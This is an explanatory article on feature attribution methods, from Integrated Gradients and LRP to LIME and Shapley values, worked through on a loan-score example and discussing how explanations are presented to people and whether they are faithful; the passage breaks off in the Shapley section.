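# Feature attribution: explaining individual model predictions and presenting the explanations to people

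## What is feature attribution, and why is presenting it a separate problem?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques that explain a single output of a machine-learning model. An attribution method gives each part of the input a number for its share in that output. For example, it might give one number to an applicant's debts and another to her years in a job, or one to each pixel of a photograph. Developers use these numbers to look for faults in a model, and a doctor can use them to see which region of a scan led to a diagnosis.

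The doctor rarely sees the raw numbers, though. A designer first has to present the attribution, which means choosing which numbers to show and what chart, colours and words to use. The presentation can fail even when the computation is correct, and a polished presentation can hide a bad computation.

### Model, baseline, attribution

Here, a model is any function f that takes an input and returns a number, the prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field's mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) assume nothing about what is inside f. It may be a neural network, a collection of decision trees or a formula on paper. The input consists of features, the units that can receive a score, such as table columns, pixels or words. If the model sorts inputs into classes, f returns the score for one class, and the attribution applies only to that class.

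*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution for an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) relative to a second input x′, called the baseline. The attribution of the prediction f(x) is a list of n numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to f(x). The definition leaves "contribution" unspecified, and attribution methods define it differently.

When people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it with what would have happened without that cause. The baseline provides this comparison. For a network that recognises objects, the usual baseline is an all-black image. Sarpong and Commey list other options, including the average input, random draws from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. Many methods also satisfy completeness, which means the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the prediction minus the baseline prediction.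 When the baseline prediction is close to zero, the attributions add up to approximately the prediction itself.

### A loan score to divide

Suppose a lender scores an applicant's risk as f = u²d − 4j, where u is how many months late her payments are, d is her debt as a multiple of her monthly income, and j is her years in the job. A higher score means a higher risk. Our applicant is two months late, owes three times her monthly income and has been in her job for a year, so her score is 2² × 3 − 4 × 1 = 8. The baseline sets all three features to zero, which gives a score of 0. How should we divide the 8 among the three features?

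The contribution of years in the job is easy to identify, since j has its own term, worth −4. The other term is worth 12 and becomes zero if either u or d is zero. The full 12 could therefore be attributed to either lateness or debt, but it can't be attributed in full to both. It is also unclear whether lateness should get a larger share because the formula squares it. Economists know this as a cost-sharing problem, in which several participants with different demands run up a joint bill that must be divided among them. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same, with the model in place of the cost function.

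Even the easy part depends on the baseline. If we compare the same applicant, under the same model, with a person who has no late payments, no debt and five years in the job, the contribution of j changes from −4 to +16, because −4 × 1 − (−4 × 5) = 16.

### What an attribution leaves out

Feature attribution is one narrow kind of explanation. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have led to another outcome. For example, if the lender refuses everyone with a score above 5, our applicant would have passed with a score of −1 had she been one month late instead of two. An example-based explanation points to a similar past applicant, and a rule-based one might read "refuse anyone over a month late who owes more than two monthly incomes". *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) makes a useful distinction between explanations that identify which attributes a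 system used and explanations of how it used them. Importance scores and saliency maps (attributions drawn over the input, usually as a heatmap) show which attributes were used, while decision trees and chains of rules show how. A list of three importance scores for the loan applicant would not reveal that the formula squares lateness and multiplies it by debt.

*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) distinguishes feature attributions, which apply to one outcome, from global feature importance, which rates how much each feature matters to the model overall. The two can differ sharply. Debt may matter a great deal across the lender's customers, but for a customer who has never paid late, u²d is zero at any level of debt, so her debt has not affected her score.

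An attribution also does not measure causes in the world. The loan formula counts late payments against an applicant, but this does not show that paying late makes people default. Our applicant may not even be able to lower u without changing other features. If she borrows to pay the late bills, d goes up. Sarpong and Commey define a causal effect by what would happen if an outside intervention changed the feature. Most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference. Their results can be read causally only under assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers rarely state those assumptions.

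People do not make these distinctions without help. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an applicant for a higher credit-card limit, whom a neural network had given 31 points. The participants saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a set of response curves, one at a time. A response curve shows how the applicant's prediction would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed. The researchers asked the same four questions about each display, knowing that no single display contained enough information to answer all four.

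| Question about the applicant | Attribution | Counterfactual | Response curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest impact? | supported | unsupported; 7 of 9 inferred it | unsupported; 9 of 9 inferred it |
| Did the current value help or hurt? | supported | unsupported; 4 of 9 inferred it | unsupported; 6 of 9 inferred it |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | unsupported; 4 of 9 inferred it | unsupported; 1 of 9 inferred it | supported |
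| What could he change to reach 50 points? | unsupported; 3 of 9 inferred it | supported | supported |

Participants generally read correctly what a display contained. When it lacked the information to answer a question, they seldom noticed and made up a rule that gave an answer. Four assumed that the sign of a contribution showed which way to move the feature; one reasoned that the negative contributors must have low values and so had to go up. This inference fails for the loan score, where the contribution of j is −4 against one baseline and +16 against another, although an extra year in the job lowers the score by 4 in both cases. Later, the participant who had assumed the low values found it "very confusing" that a global ranking differed from the ranking for the one applicant. Nine interviews cannot establish how common such errors are, but they do show that the errors can seem reasonable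 to the people making them.

### From the model to a decision

*Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes the steps from a model's prediction to a human decision. An attribution method turns the prediction into one number per pixel, and a visualization turns the numbers into a picture. A person then interprets the picture and decides. The paper treats both the attribution algorithm and the visualization as parts of the explanation, because the person sees only the picture. It measures success by the combined accuracy of the person and the model, so a weakness at any step can lower that accuracy.

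A person may fail to understand the picture for at least three reasons, according to the paper:

- The model works unlike a human. A loan officer who adds up penalty points will find a score that multiplies debt by squared lateness odd, however good the attribution and the chart are.
- The attribution method distorts the model, for instance by giving debt a zero in our example, although the score would drop by 12 without it.
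- The visualization distorts the numbers, as a bar chart does when its axis cuts off the longest bar.

All of these look the same to the loan officer, who sees a chart that makes no sense, but they need different fixes. If the model really is odd, a chart that looks odd is correct and should stay that way. If a designer tidies it until it matches what experts expect, the experts lose the chance to notice that the model has found something they missed or is relying on something irrelevant. Sundararajan and colleagues call this a route to confirmation bias. They also warn that people tend to ignore a cluttered display.

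I would not treat that list as complete, and the interviews above are the reason.

The charts followed established formats, and participants read the displayed facts well enough but made mistakes in what they inferred from them. That also casts doubt on the paper's decision to leave out text models because one can simply print a number beside each word. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this kind of failure. In its scheme, an explanation succeeds only if the model predicts accurately, the explainer is faithful and meets the user's needs, and the user understands and uses the result properly. Requiring an accurate prediction is debatable, since a developer looking for errors most needs good explanations of wrong predictions.

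Software designers and funders make a similar division. In *X-SYS*, a blueprint for explanation software, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026) treat how people experience and act on explanations and how engineers produce them as "two different design problems". DARPA, the American defence research agency, launched a programme on explainable AI in 2017. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha report that it listed explainable models, explanation interfaces and the psychology of explanation as separate challenges.

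### Good numbers shown badly, bad numbers shown well

A retinal photograph from the 2019 visualization paper shows how a display can hide information in an attribution. Specialists had diagnosed severe diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, and a neural network predicted the same. The researchers computed one attribution for this prediction and drew it twice. In the first version, each pixel's brightness was proportional to its attribution value. A few pixels had very large values, so most of the others came out nearly black, and many of the small haemorrhages that justify the diagnosis were invisible. In the second, the researchers capped the extreme values, and the haemorrhages appeared. Both ophthalmologists who assessed this image preferred the capped version.

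The example shows that a doctor can see or miss the evidence for a diagnosis depending on how the same numbers are displayed. It does not show that capping is better in general. Across all 87 images, doctors preferred the plain version by about two to one, largely because the capped version also highlighted irrelevant regions. The researchers did not test whether the attribution was true to the network.

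Guided Backpropagation is an example of the opposite case. It traces a network's output back to the pixels, discarding negative values on the way. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, until no learned weights remained. The saliency maps from Guided Backpropagation did not change. An edge detector, which marks outlines in a photograph without using a trained model, produced very similar pictures. The maps probably appeal to viewers because the outline of a bird is what they expect a bird classifier to use. But because the maps don't depend on what the network has learned, they can't help anyone find a fault in it.

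### Faithfulness and plausibility

In the opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to distinguish two qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process behind the model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. The Guided Backpropagation maps are plausible but unfaithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model's prediction is wrong. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines plausibility slightly differently, as agreement with the user's own understanding of the model, so the same explanation can be plausible to a doctor and implausible to an engineer.

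Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached that prediction. *How do I fool you?* (2019) reports an experiment that supports this worry, in which 41 domain experts were asked whether they trusted a model enough to deploy it. Experts who saw the model's actual workings, which included race and gender, were unwilling to deploy it, as were those who saw an explanation that included both. Two other explanations of the same model misled experts into trusting it.

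If people perform better with an explanation, that is evidence that it is useful, but not that it is faithful to the model. In a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights parts of a text as the grounds for its prediction. It highlights random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they will trust correct predictions more often and perform better, even though every explanation is false as an account of the model. A plain confidence score could have given them the same benefit without any claim about which words mattered.

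Asking people whether an explanation is faithful does not help either, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers instead use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the results of such tests vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that no explanation is strictly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, and they propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. Even in the loan example, where anyone can read the whole formula, the formula does not determine how much of the 12 belongs to lateness and how much to debt.

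## How do gradient-based methods compute an attribution?

Training a neural network involves computing how sensitive the output is to each weight. Backpropagation does this by working backward from the output, layer by layer, and multiplying derivatives using the chain rule. If it continues to the input, the same pass also gives the output's sensitivity to every feature. Gradient-based attribution methods build on this backward pass, and several were developed to fix a defect in another.

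### The gradient, and the gradient times the input

The simplest attribution is the gradient, aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the prediction changes when feature i changes and the others stay fixed. For the loan score f = u²d − 4j, the derivatives are 2ud, u² and −4. Our applicant has u = 2, d = 3 and j = 1, so her gradient is (12, 4, −4) for lateness, debt and years in the job.

These numbers are rates, so they depend on the units. The 12 means 12 points per extra month late. This rate holds only for small changes, and a whole extra month would add 15 points. If the lender recorded lateness in weeks, the 12 would drop to just under 3 and debt would rank above lateness, even though the applicant and the model would be the same.

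Multiplying each rate by the feature's value removes this problem, because the units cancel. The idea comes from linear models, where practitioners routinely multiply coefficients by feature values. Gradient times input, aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, gives our applicant (24, 12, −4). These attributions add up to 32, but her score is 8. The term u²d adds 12 points to the score, but the method counts them once for each of the term's three factors (u, u and d), which makes 36. In a linear model every term has a single factor, so each term is counted once and the sum is correct.

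### SmoothGrad

In deep networks the gradient can change sharply between two almost identical photographs, and the saliency map looks like speckle. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input, computes the gradient, repeats this N times and takes the average:

aᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ ∂f(x + εₙ)/∂xᵢ

Sarpong and Commey point out that, with enough copies, this average is the exact gradient of a different model, a blurred version of f whose output at x is the mean of f over the noisy copies. Many implementations average absolute values instead, which does not give the gradient of any blurred model. In the loan example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each feature changes the gradient from (12, 4, −4) to (12, 5, −4), because the average of u² over the noisy copies is 4 + 1. More noise makes the map smoother, but it also widens the gap between the lender's model and the blurred model that the map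 describes.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) tested SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies per image. SmoothGrad raised one localisation score from 0.56 for the plain gradient to 0.79. This score rewards maps whose strongest pixels lie on the object. The increase makes the maps more plausible, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since a network may rely on the background.

### Saturation and the 2017 axioms

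Neither repair helps when the gradient is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give a minimal example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard network component, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. We can read x as months late and f as a penalty that rises to 1 over the first month and then stays there. A customer who is two months late pays 1, while one who is on time pays 0. Lateness is the only feature, so it must account for the whole penalty. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero, because being a few days more or less late would not change the penalty.

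Such a unit is saturated. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because 2 × 0 is still 0, although *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says this method mitigates saturation. SmoothGrad doesn't help either unless the noise is large enough to move some copies of the input below x = 1. A unit that flattens gradually causes nearly the same problem. For f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), Sarpong and Commey calculate a gradient of about 0.034 at x = 1, although the output has risen by 0.993 since x = 0.

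Sundararajan and colleagues had found that no experiment they could think of separated the errors of an attribution method from the oddities of the model. They therefore started from axioms, properties that any acceptable method should have, and they treated two as fundamental:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and the predictions differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
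- **Implementation invariance.** If two networks give the same output for every possible input, their attributions are identical, however differently engineers have wired them.

Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs between the input and the baseline, its attribution must equal the whole difference in f's output. The paper adds three more axioms. The dummy axiom says that a feature f does not depend on gets zero attribution. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. Symmetry means that two features that are interchangeable in f get equal attributions if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

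The plain gradient satisfies implementation invariance because it depends only on the function, but it breaks sensitivity, as the saturated penalty shows. Guided Backpropagation also breaks sensitivity, because it discards negative signals during the backward pass. In the network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), raising x₂ can lower the output, but Guided Backpropagation always assigns x₂ an attribution of zero.

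### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and averages the gradient over the whole way:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the saturated penalty, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½, and ½ × 2 = 1, the full penalty. For the loan applicant and the zero baseline, the points on the line are (2α, 3α, α), and the integrals are:

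- lateness: 2 × ∫₀¹ 2(2α)(3α) dα = 2 × ∫₀¹ 12α² dα = 2 × 4 = 8
- debt: 3 × ∫₀¹ (2α)² dα = 3 × 4/3 = 4
- years in the job: 1 × ∫₀¹ (−4) dα = −4

The attributions add up to 8, which is her score minus the baseline score of 0. They always add up to this difference. At the point α, the score is 12α³ − 4α, and it grows at the rate 36α² − 4. By the chain rule, this rate is the sum of a part due to lateness (24α²), a part due to debt (12α²) and a part due to the job (−4). Adding up each part along the path gives the three attributions, so their total is the whole rate added up along the path, which is the change in the score.

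Nobody can solve the integral on paper for a real network, so the software approximates it by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. With a baseline of zero, a single step taken at the input gives gradient times input. The following table applies this sum to the loan score.

| Steps | Lateness | Debt | Years in the job | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (gradient × input) | 24 | 12 | −4 | 32 |
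| 20 | 8.61 | 4.31 | −4 | 8.92 |
| 50 | 8.24 | 4.12 | −4 | 8.36 |
| 300 | 8.04 | 4.02 | −4 | 8.06 |
| exact | 8 | 4 | −4 | 8 |

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of f(x) − f(x′), though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They advise developers to check the sum against this difference and add steps if the gap is too wide. A subtler error arises with classifiers because the most likely class may change along the line. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which uses 50 steps, therefore computes every gradient for the class predicted at the input. Otherwise the sum would mix gradients of different functions and completeness would fail.

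The 2017 paper also describes using the method to find a fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours, because the architecture did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms.

### Why a straight line?

Suppose we take another path from the baseline applicant to ours, making her two months late before giving her any debts. While d is zero, lateness adds nothing to the u²d term, so debt gets all 12 of that term's points. In the opposite order, lateness gets all 12. Every path gives a complete attribution because the total depends only on the end points, but the division among features depends on the path. Guided Integrated Gradients, a later variant, uses the gradients along the way to determine the path. According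 to Sarpong and Commey, it keeps completeness but loses symmetry.

To justify using a straight-line path, Sundararajan and colleagues first cited a theorem from the economics of cost sharing that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and completeness. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

Both steps have gaps. The first relies on results about cost functions, which do not transfer directly to neural networks, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gave counterexamples to it. The second fails because the symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values in both the input and the baseline, so a path that is straight in those cases can still bend in all others.

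Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the argument with different axioms. In one version, they consider only paths on which no feature reverses direction, and they require, in addition to symmetry, that changing units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave the attributions unchanged. Integrated Gradients is then the only method that meets the requirements. Another version uses the fact that Integrated Gradients divides a product of features in proportion to their exponents. In u²d, the exponents are 2 and 1, so lateness gets two thirds of the 12 and debt gets one third. Together with a continuity condition, this rule determines the method for all smooth functions.

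Sarpong and Commey think that several independent derivations strengthen the case for the method. They object that each derivation fixes the path in advance, but only one of the four assumes a path. The axioms are more likely to be the weak point. One derivation requires that when a model depends only on the sum of its features, each feature's share be proportional to its value. This rule is natural for investors who pool money, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for a model's inputs. They doubt that a single best method exists.

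The formula also does not always give an attribution. For the function max(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), every point on the straight line between them has x₁ = x₂. The function has no gradient at those points, so the attribution is undefined.

### Redistribution: LRP and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT date from 2015 and 2016, before Integrated Gradients. Both make one backward pass through the network, but they divide a fixed total among the units of each layer instead of multiplying slopes.

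In LRP the total is the prediction f(x), and a unit's share of it is its relevance. Each unit j passes its relevance Rⱼ back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If unit i has the value xᵢ and the weight wᵢⱼ connects it to j, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and its relevance is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the features' scores add up to f(x). When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the shares become very large. The ε-rule prevents this by adding a small constant to the denominator. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Practitioners often use different rules in different layers, and Sarpong and Commey report that such mixtures have proved more faithful in experiments than any single rule.

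DeepLIFT divides f(x) − f(x′) among the features instead. It also runs the network on the baseline and records how much each unit's value differs between the two runs. Under its Rescale rule, a unit's multiplier is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. In the saturated penalty, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is ½, where the gradient would be 0. DeepLIFT multiplies the multipliers along each route through the network, adds up the routes, and multiplies the result by xᵢ − x′ᵢ (*OPTIMUS-Prime*, 2026). The late customer's attribution is therefore ½ × 2 = 1, the correct answer, computed without an integral. A second rule, RevealCancel, handles positive and negative contributions separately for cases where they would mask each other.

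The price is implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks:

- first network: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- second network: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks give the same output for every input, and for x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 that output is 1. In the first network, the final unit receives 3 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and a constant −1 (a bias). LRP divides the output of 1 in the ratio 3 to −1, which gives attributions of 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂. The second network subtracts the constant earlier, in the x₁ branch, so the final unit receives 2 and −1, and these are also the LRP attributions. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives the same attributions as LRP for each network, while Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

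Training could produce either arrangement by chance, and a loan applicant should not get a different explanation because of that. Dependence on the wiring is less clearly a fault when an engineer is studying one particular network. Surveys disagree about whether LRP satisfies the axiom. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists it as violating the axiom, while Sarpong and Commey mark LRP and DeepLIFT as satisfying it under standard rules in one table and only conditionally in another. The counterexample above uses standard rules, so it should settle the question.

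### When the methods coincide

These methods are more similar than their descriptions suggest. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proved that LRP with the ε-rule and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule are both backpropagation with the slope of each activation function replaced by a different one. Gradient times input uses the true slope σ′(z), where σ is a unit's activation function and z is its input (notation from Deng, Pei and colleagues, *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, 2025). LRP uses σ(z)/z, and DeepLIFT uses (σ(z) − σ(z̄))/(z − z̄), where z̄ is the unit's input in the baseline run.

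For a ReLU, σ(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is the ReLU's slope. Deng and colleagues conclude from this that the ε-rule and gradient times input are equivalent if and only if the network uses ReLUs. Sarpong and Commey add the condition that the network has no biases. The difference seems to come from how the ε-rule handles the bias. In the first of the two networks above, including the bias in z gives attributions of 3 and −1, the same as gradient times input. The version that gives 1.5 and −0.5 leaves the bias out of the denominator and spreads its effect over the two features. Comparing two LRP programs therefore requires knowing which version each one uses.

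In ReLU networks without biases, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also returns the same numbers as the other three methods. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so the gradient stays the same along the line from zero to the input, and averaging it changes nothing. These numbers also add up to the prediction, so Sarpong and Commey are too strict when they say that gradient times input is complete only for linear models.

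The shortcut can fail with other activation functions. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, equals ½ at z = 0, so σ(z)/z grows without limit as z approaches zero. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) reports that relevance scores computed this way explode and become unusable.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM gives up on single pixels and scores regions of an image. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers produce a stack of grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly some pattern, perhaps a beak or a stretch of fur, is present at each position. An older method, CAM, could draw a map from the last of these layers only if the network had a particular kind of final stage. Grad-CAM removes that restriction by taking the weights from gradients:

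1. Compute the gradient of the class score f with respect to every cell of every channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. Average the gradients over each channel k. The average αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ is the channel's weight, where Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value in cell (i, j) and Z is the number of cells.
3. Multiply each channel by its weight, add up the channels and set negative results to zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
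4. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the photograph and draw it as a heatmap.

The third step removes evidence against the class, so the map shows only evidence for it and its values do not add up to the prediction. The second step can also lose evidence for the class. For example, if a channel has two cells with values 3 and 0 and gradients +1 and −1, the average gradient is 0, and the channel contributes nothing to the map even though its first cell supports the class. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and so keeps the 3. Sarpong and Commey describe its maps as more faithful and less smooth. Enlarging the grid produces a blurred patch in the heatmap that looks more precisely placed than the coarse grid allows.

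### Cost and access

The table sets the axioms beside the computing cost. One pass means one run forward through the network and one back.

| Method | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Scores add up to | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | yes | no fixed total | 1 |
| Gradient × input | no | yes | f(x) − f(0), for linear models and bias-free ReLU networks | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | no | yes | no fixed total | one per noisy copy |
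| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | f(x) − f(x′) | one per step |
| LRP | depends on the rules | no | f(x) | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | yes | no | f(x) − f(x′) | 1, plus a forward run on the baseline |
| Grad-CAM | depends on the layer | depends on the layer | no fixed total | 1 |

The gap in running time is smaller than the number of passes implies, probably because a computer can process many steps of Integrated Gradients at once. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) measured about 0.05 seconds per short text for DeepLIFT, roughly a tenth of the time for Integrated Gradients with 300 steps. DeepLIFT was one of the two worst performers in that comparison on tests that remove or isolate the highest-scoring words. The extra time for Integrated Gradients hardly matters when explaining a single medical image, but it might when explaining millions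 of loan decisions.

All of these methods need access to the model itself, so a customer who can only send inputs to a company's model and read the answers cannot use them. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients have the fewest requirements, since standard software can already compute gradients. LRP and DeepLIFT need a redistribution rule for every type of operation in the network. The rules above cover only weighted sums and activation functions, so they could not handle even the product u²d in the loan formula, and transformers need rules of their own. Grad-CAM needs a convolutional layer. None of these methods work on a collection of decision trees, because its output moves in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

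## How do methods that remove features compute an attribution?

Removal-based methods systematically remove features from a model's input and measure how the output changes. For example, a customer who can only send inputs to a lender's model can delete her debts from the application. If the score drops, the debts were raising it. These methods need no gradients, so they work on decision trees as well as neural networks, but they have to run the model many times.

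*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods that remove features by three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to track, and how to summarize the results as an explanation. Most of the attribution methods for single predictions track the prediction itself. A few track the model's error instead, so their scores show which features made the prediction more accurate.

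Removing a feature is harder than it sounds, because few models accept an input with a gap in it. A value function v(S) fills the gap: it states what we take the prediction to be when only the features in the set S are present. For the loan score f = u²d − 4j, we can set absent features to their baseline value of zero. Other value functions average the prediction over values taken from other applicants, and they differ in whether those values must fit the features that remain. Our applicant (u = 2, d = 3, j = 1) has three features, so there are eight sets:

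| Features present | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| lateness | 0 |
| debt | 0 |
| job | −4 |
| lateness, debt | 12 |
| lateness, job | −4 |
| debt, job | −4 |
| all three | 8 |

Occlusion, LIME and the Shapley value all work from these eight numbers. They differ in how they combine them.

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records the change: aᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i), where N is the set of all features. Without lateness the applicant's score is −4, so lateness gets 8 − (−4) = 12. Debt also gets 12, and years in the job get 8 − 12 = −4. The attribution (12, 12, −4) adds up to 20, but the score is 8. Removing either lateness or debt eliminates the u²d term, so occlusion counts that term twice.

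Redundant features cause the opposite error. Suppose the lender adds 10 points for anyone who has missed a payment or overdrawn an account, and an applicant has done both. Removing either fact alone leaves the 10 points in place, so both facts get an attribution of zero.

The best-known early use is in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, where Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across each picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability dropped sharply, and if a ball in the picture stayed visible, the most likely class became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel in the last convolutional layer responded to some text on the car, but the prediction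 depended most on a wheel.

A grey square adds a new object to the picture, which may itself affect the network's output. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that uses a patch of random pixels to reduce this risk. Both forms of occlusion take little compute because they need one run of the model per feature or position, plus one for the original input.

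### LIME

LIME removes many features at once and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Divide the input into units that a person can recognise, such as words or superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels).
2. Draw random masks. A mask lists the units to keep. The rest disappear from the text or turn grey in the image.
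3. Run the model on every masked input.
4. Weight each masked input by its nearness to the original, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ controls how fast the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear model b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + bₙzₙ to the predictions, where zᵢ is 1 if the mask keeps unit i and 0 otherwise. Allow at most K non-zero coefficients, so that a person can read the result.

The coefficients are the attribution. For the loan applicant we can skip the sampling and fit the linear model to all eight masks. If every mask has equal weight, the best coefficient for a feature is the average prediction over the four masks that keep it, minus the average over the four that remove it. For lateness:

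- kept: (0 + 12 − 4 + 8) / 4 = 4
- removed: (0 + 0 − 4 − 4) / 4 = −2
- coefficient: 4 − (−2) = 6

Debt also gets 6, and the job gets −1 − 3 = −4, so the attribution is (6, 6, −4). Now let the weight halve with each removed feature, from 1 for the full application to ⅛ for the empty one. The same rule applies with weighted averages:

- kept: (1 × 8 + ½ × 12 + ½ × (−4) + ¼ × 0) / 2.25 = 5.33
- removed: (½ × (−4) + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−4) + ⅛ × 0) / 1.125 = −2.67
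- coefficient: 5.33 − (−2.67) = 8

The attribution is now (8, 8, −4). The attribution to lateness rises because lateness only matters when debt is present, and masks that keep debt now count for more. If the weights fell even faster, the result would approach occlusion's (12, 12, −4).

This weighting simplifies LIME's. LIME draws its masks at random, uses a distance function that depends on the type of data, and drops all but K features, and the shortcut through averages may not work with its weights. The example still shows how much the result depends on the nearness setting, which has no obviously right value. It also shows that a linear fit can be inaccurate. With their constants b₀ included, the two fitted models predict 5 and 6.67 for an applicant whose score is 8. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the model is highly non-linear even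 near the input, and they suggest measuring the quality of the fit and showing it to the user. They also caution that the chosen units may be unable to explain a prediction. For example, no list of present and absent superpixels can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

LIME has still found real faults in models. A text classifier in the LIME paper separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

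Because the masks are random, two runs of LIME can also give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because it weights the samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disagrees and lists sampling around the input among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. More samples reduce the noise but take longer to process. With 5,000 samples, a laptop took under three seconds to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees, while an explanation for a large image network took about ten minutes.

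### The Shapley value

Integrated Gradients moves all the features from the baseline to the input together. We could instead let them arrive one at a time and credit each with the change it makes on arrival. The credit then depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. Three features have six:

| Order of arrival | Lateness | Debt | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| lateness, debt, job | 0 | 12 | −4 |
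| lateness, job, debt | 0 | 12 | −4 |
| debt, lateness, job | 12 | 0 | −4 |
| debt, job, lateness | 12 | 0 | −4 |
| job, lateness, debt | 0 | 12 | −4 |
| job, debt, lateness | 12 | 0 | −4 |
| **average** | **6** | **6** | **−4** |

Every row adds up to 8, so the averages do too. Occlusion looks only at the orders in which a feature comes last.

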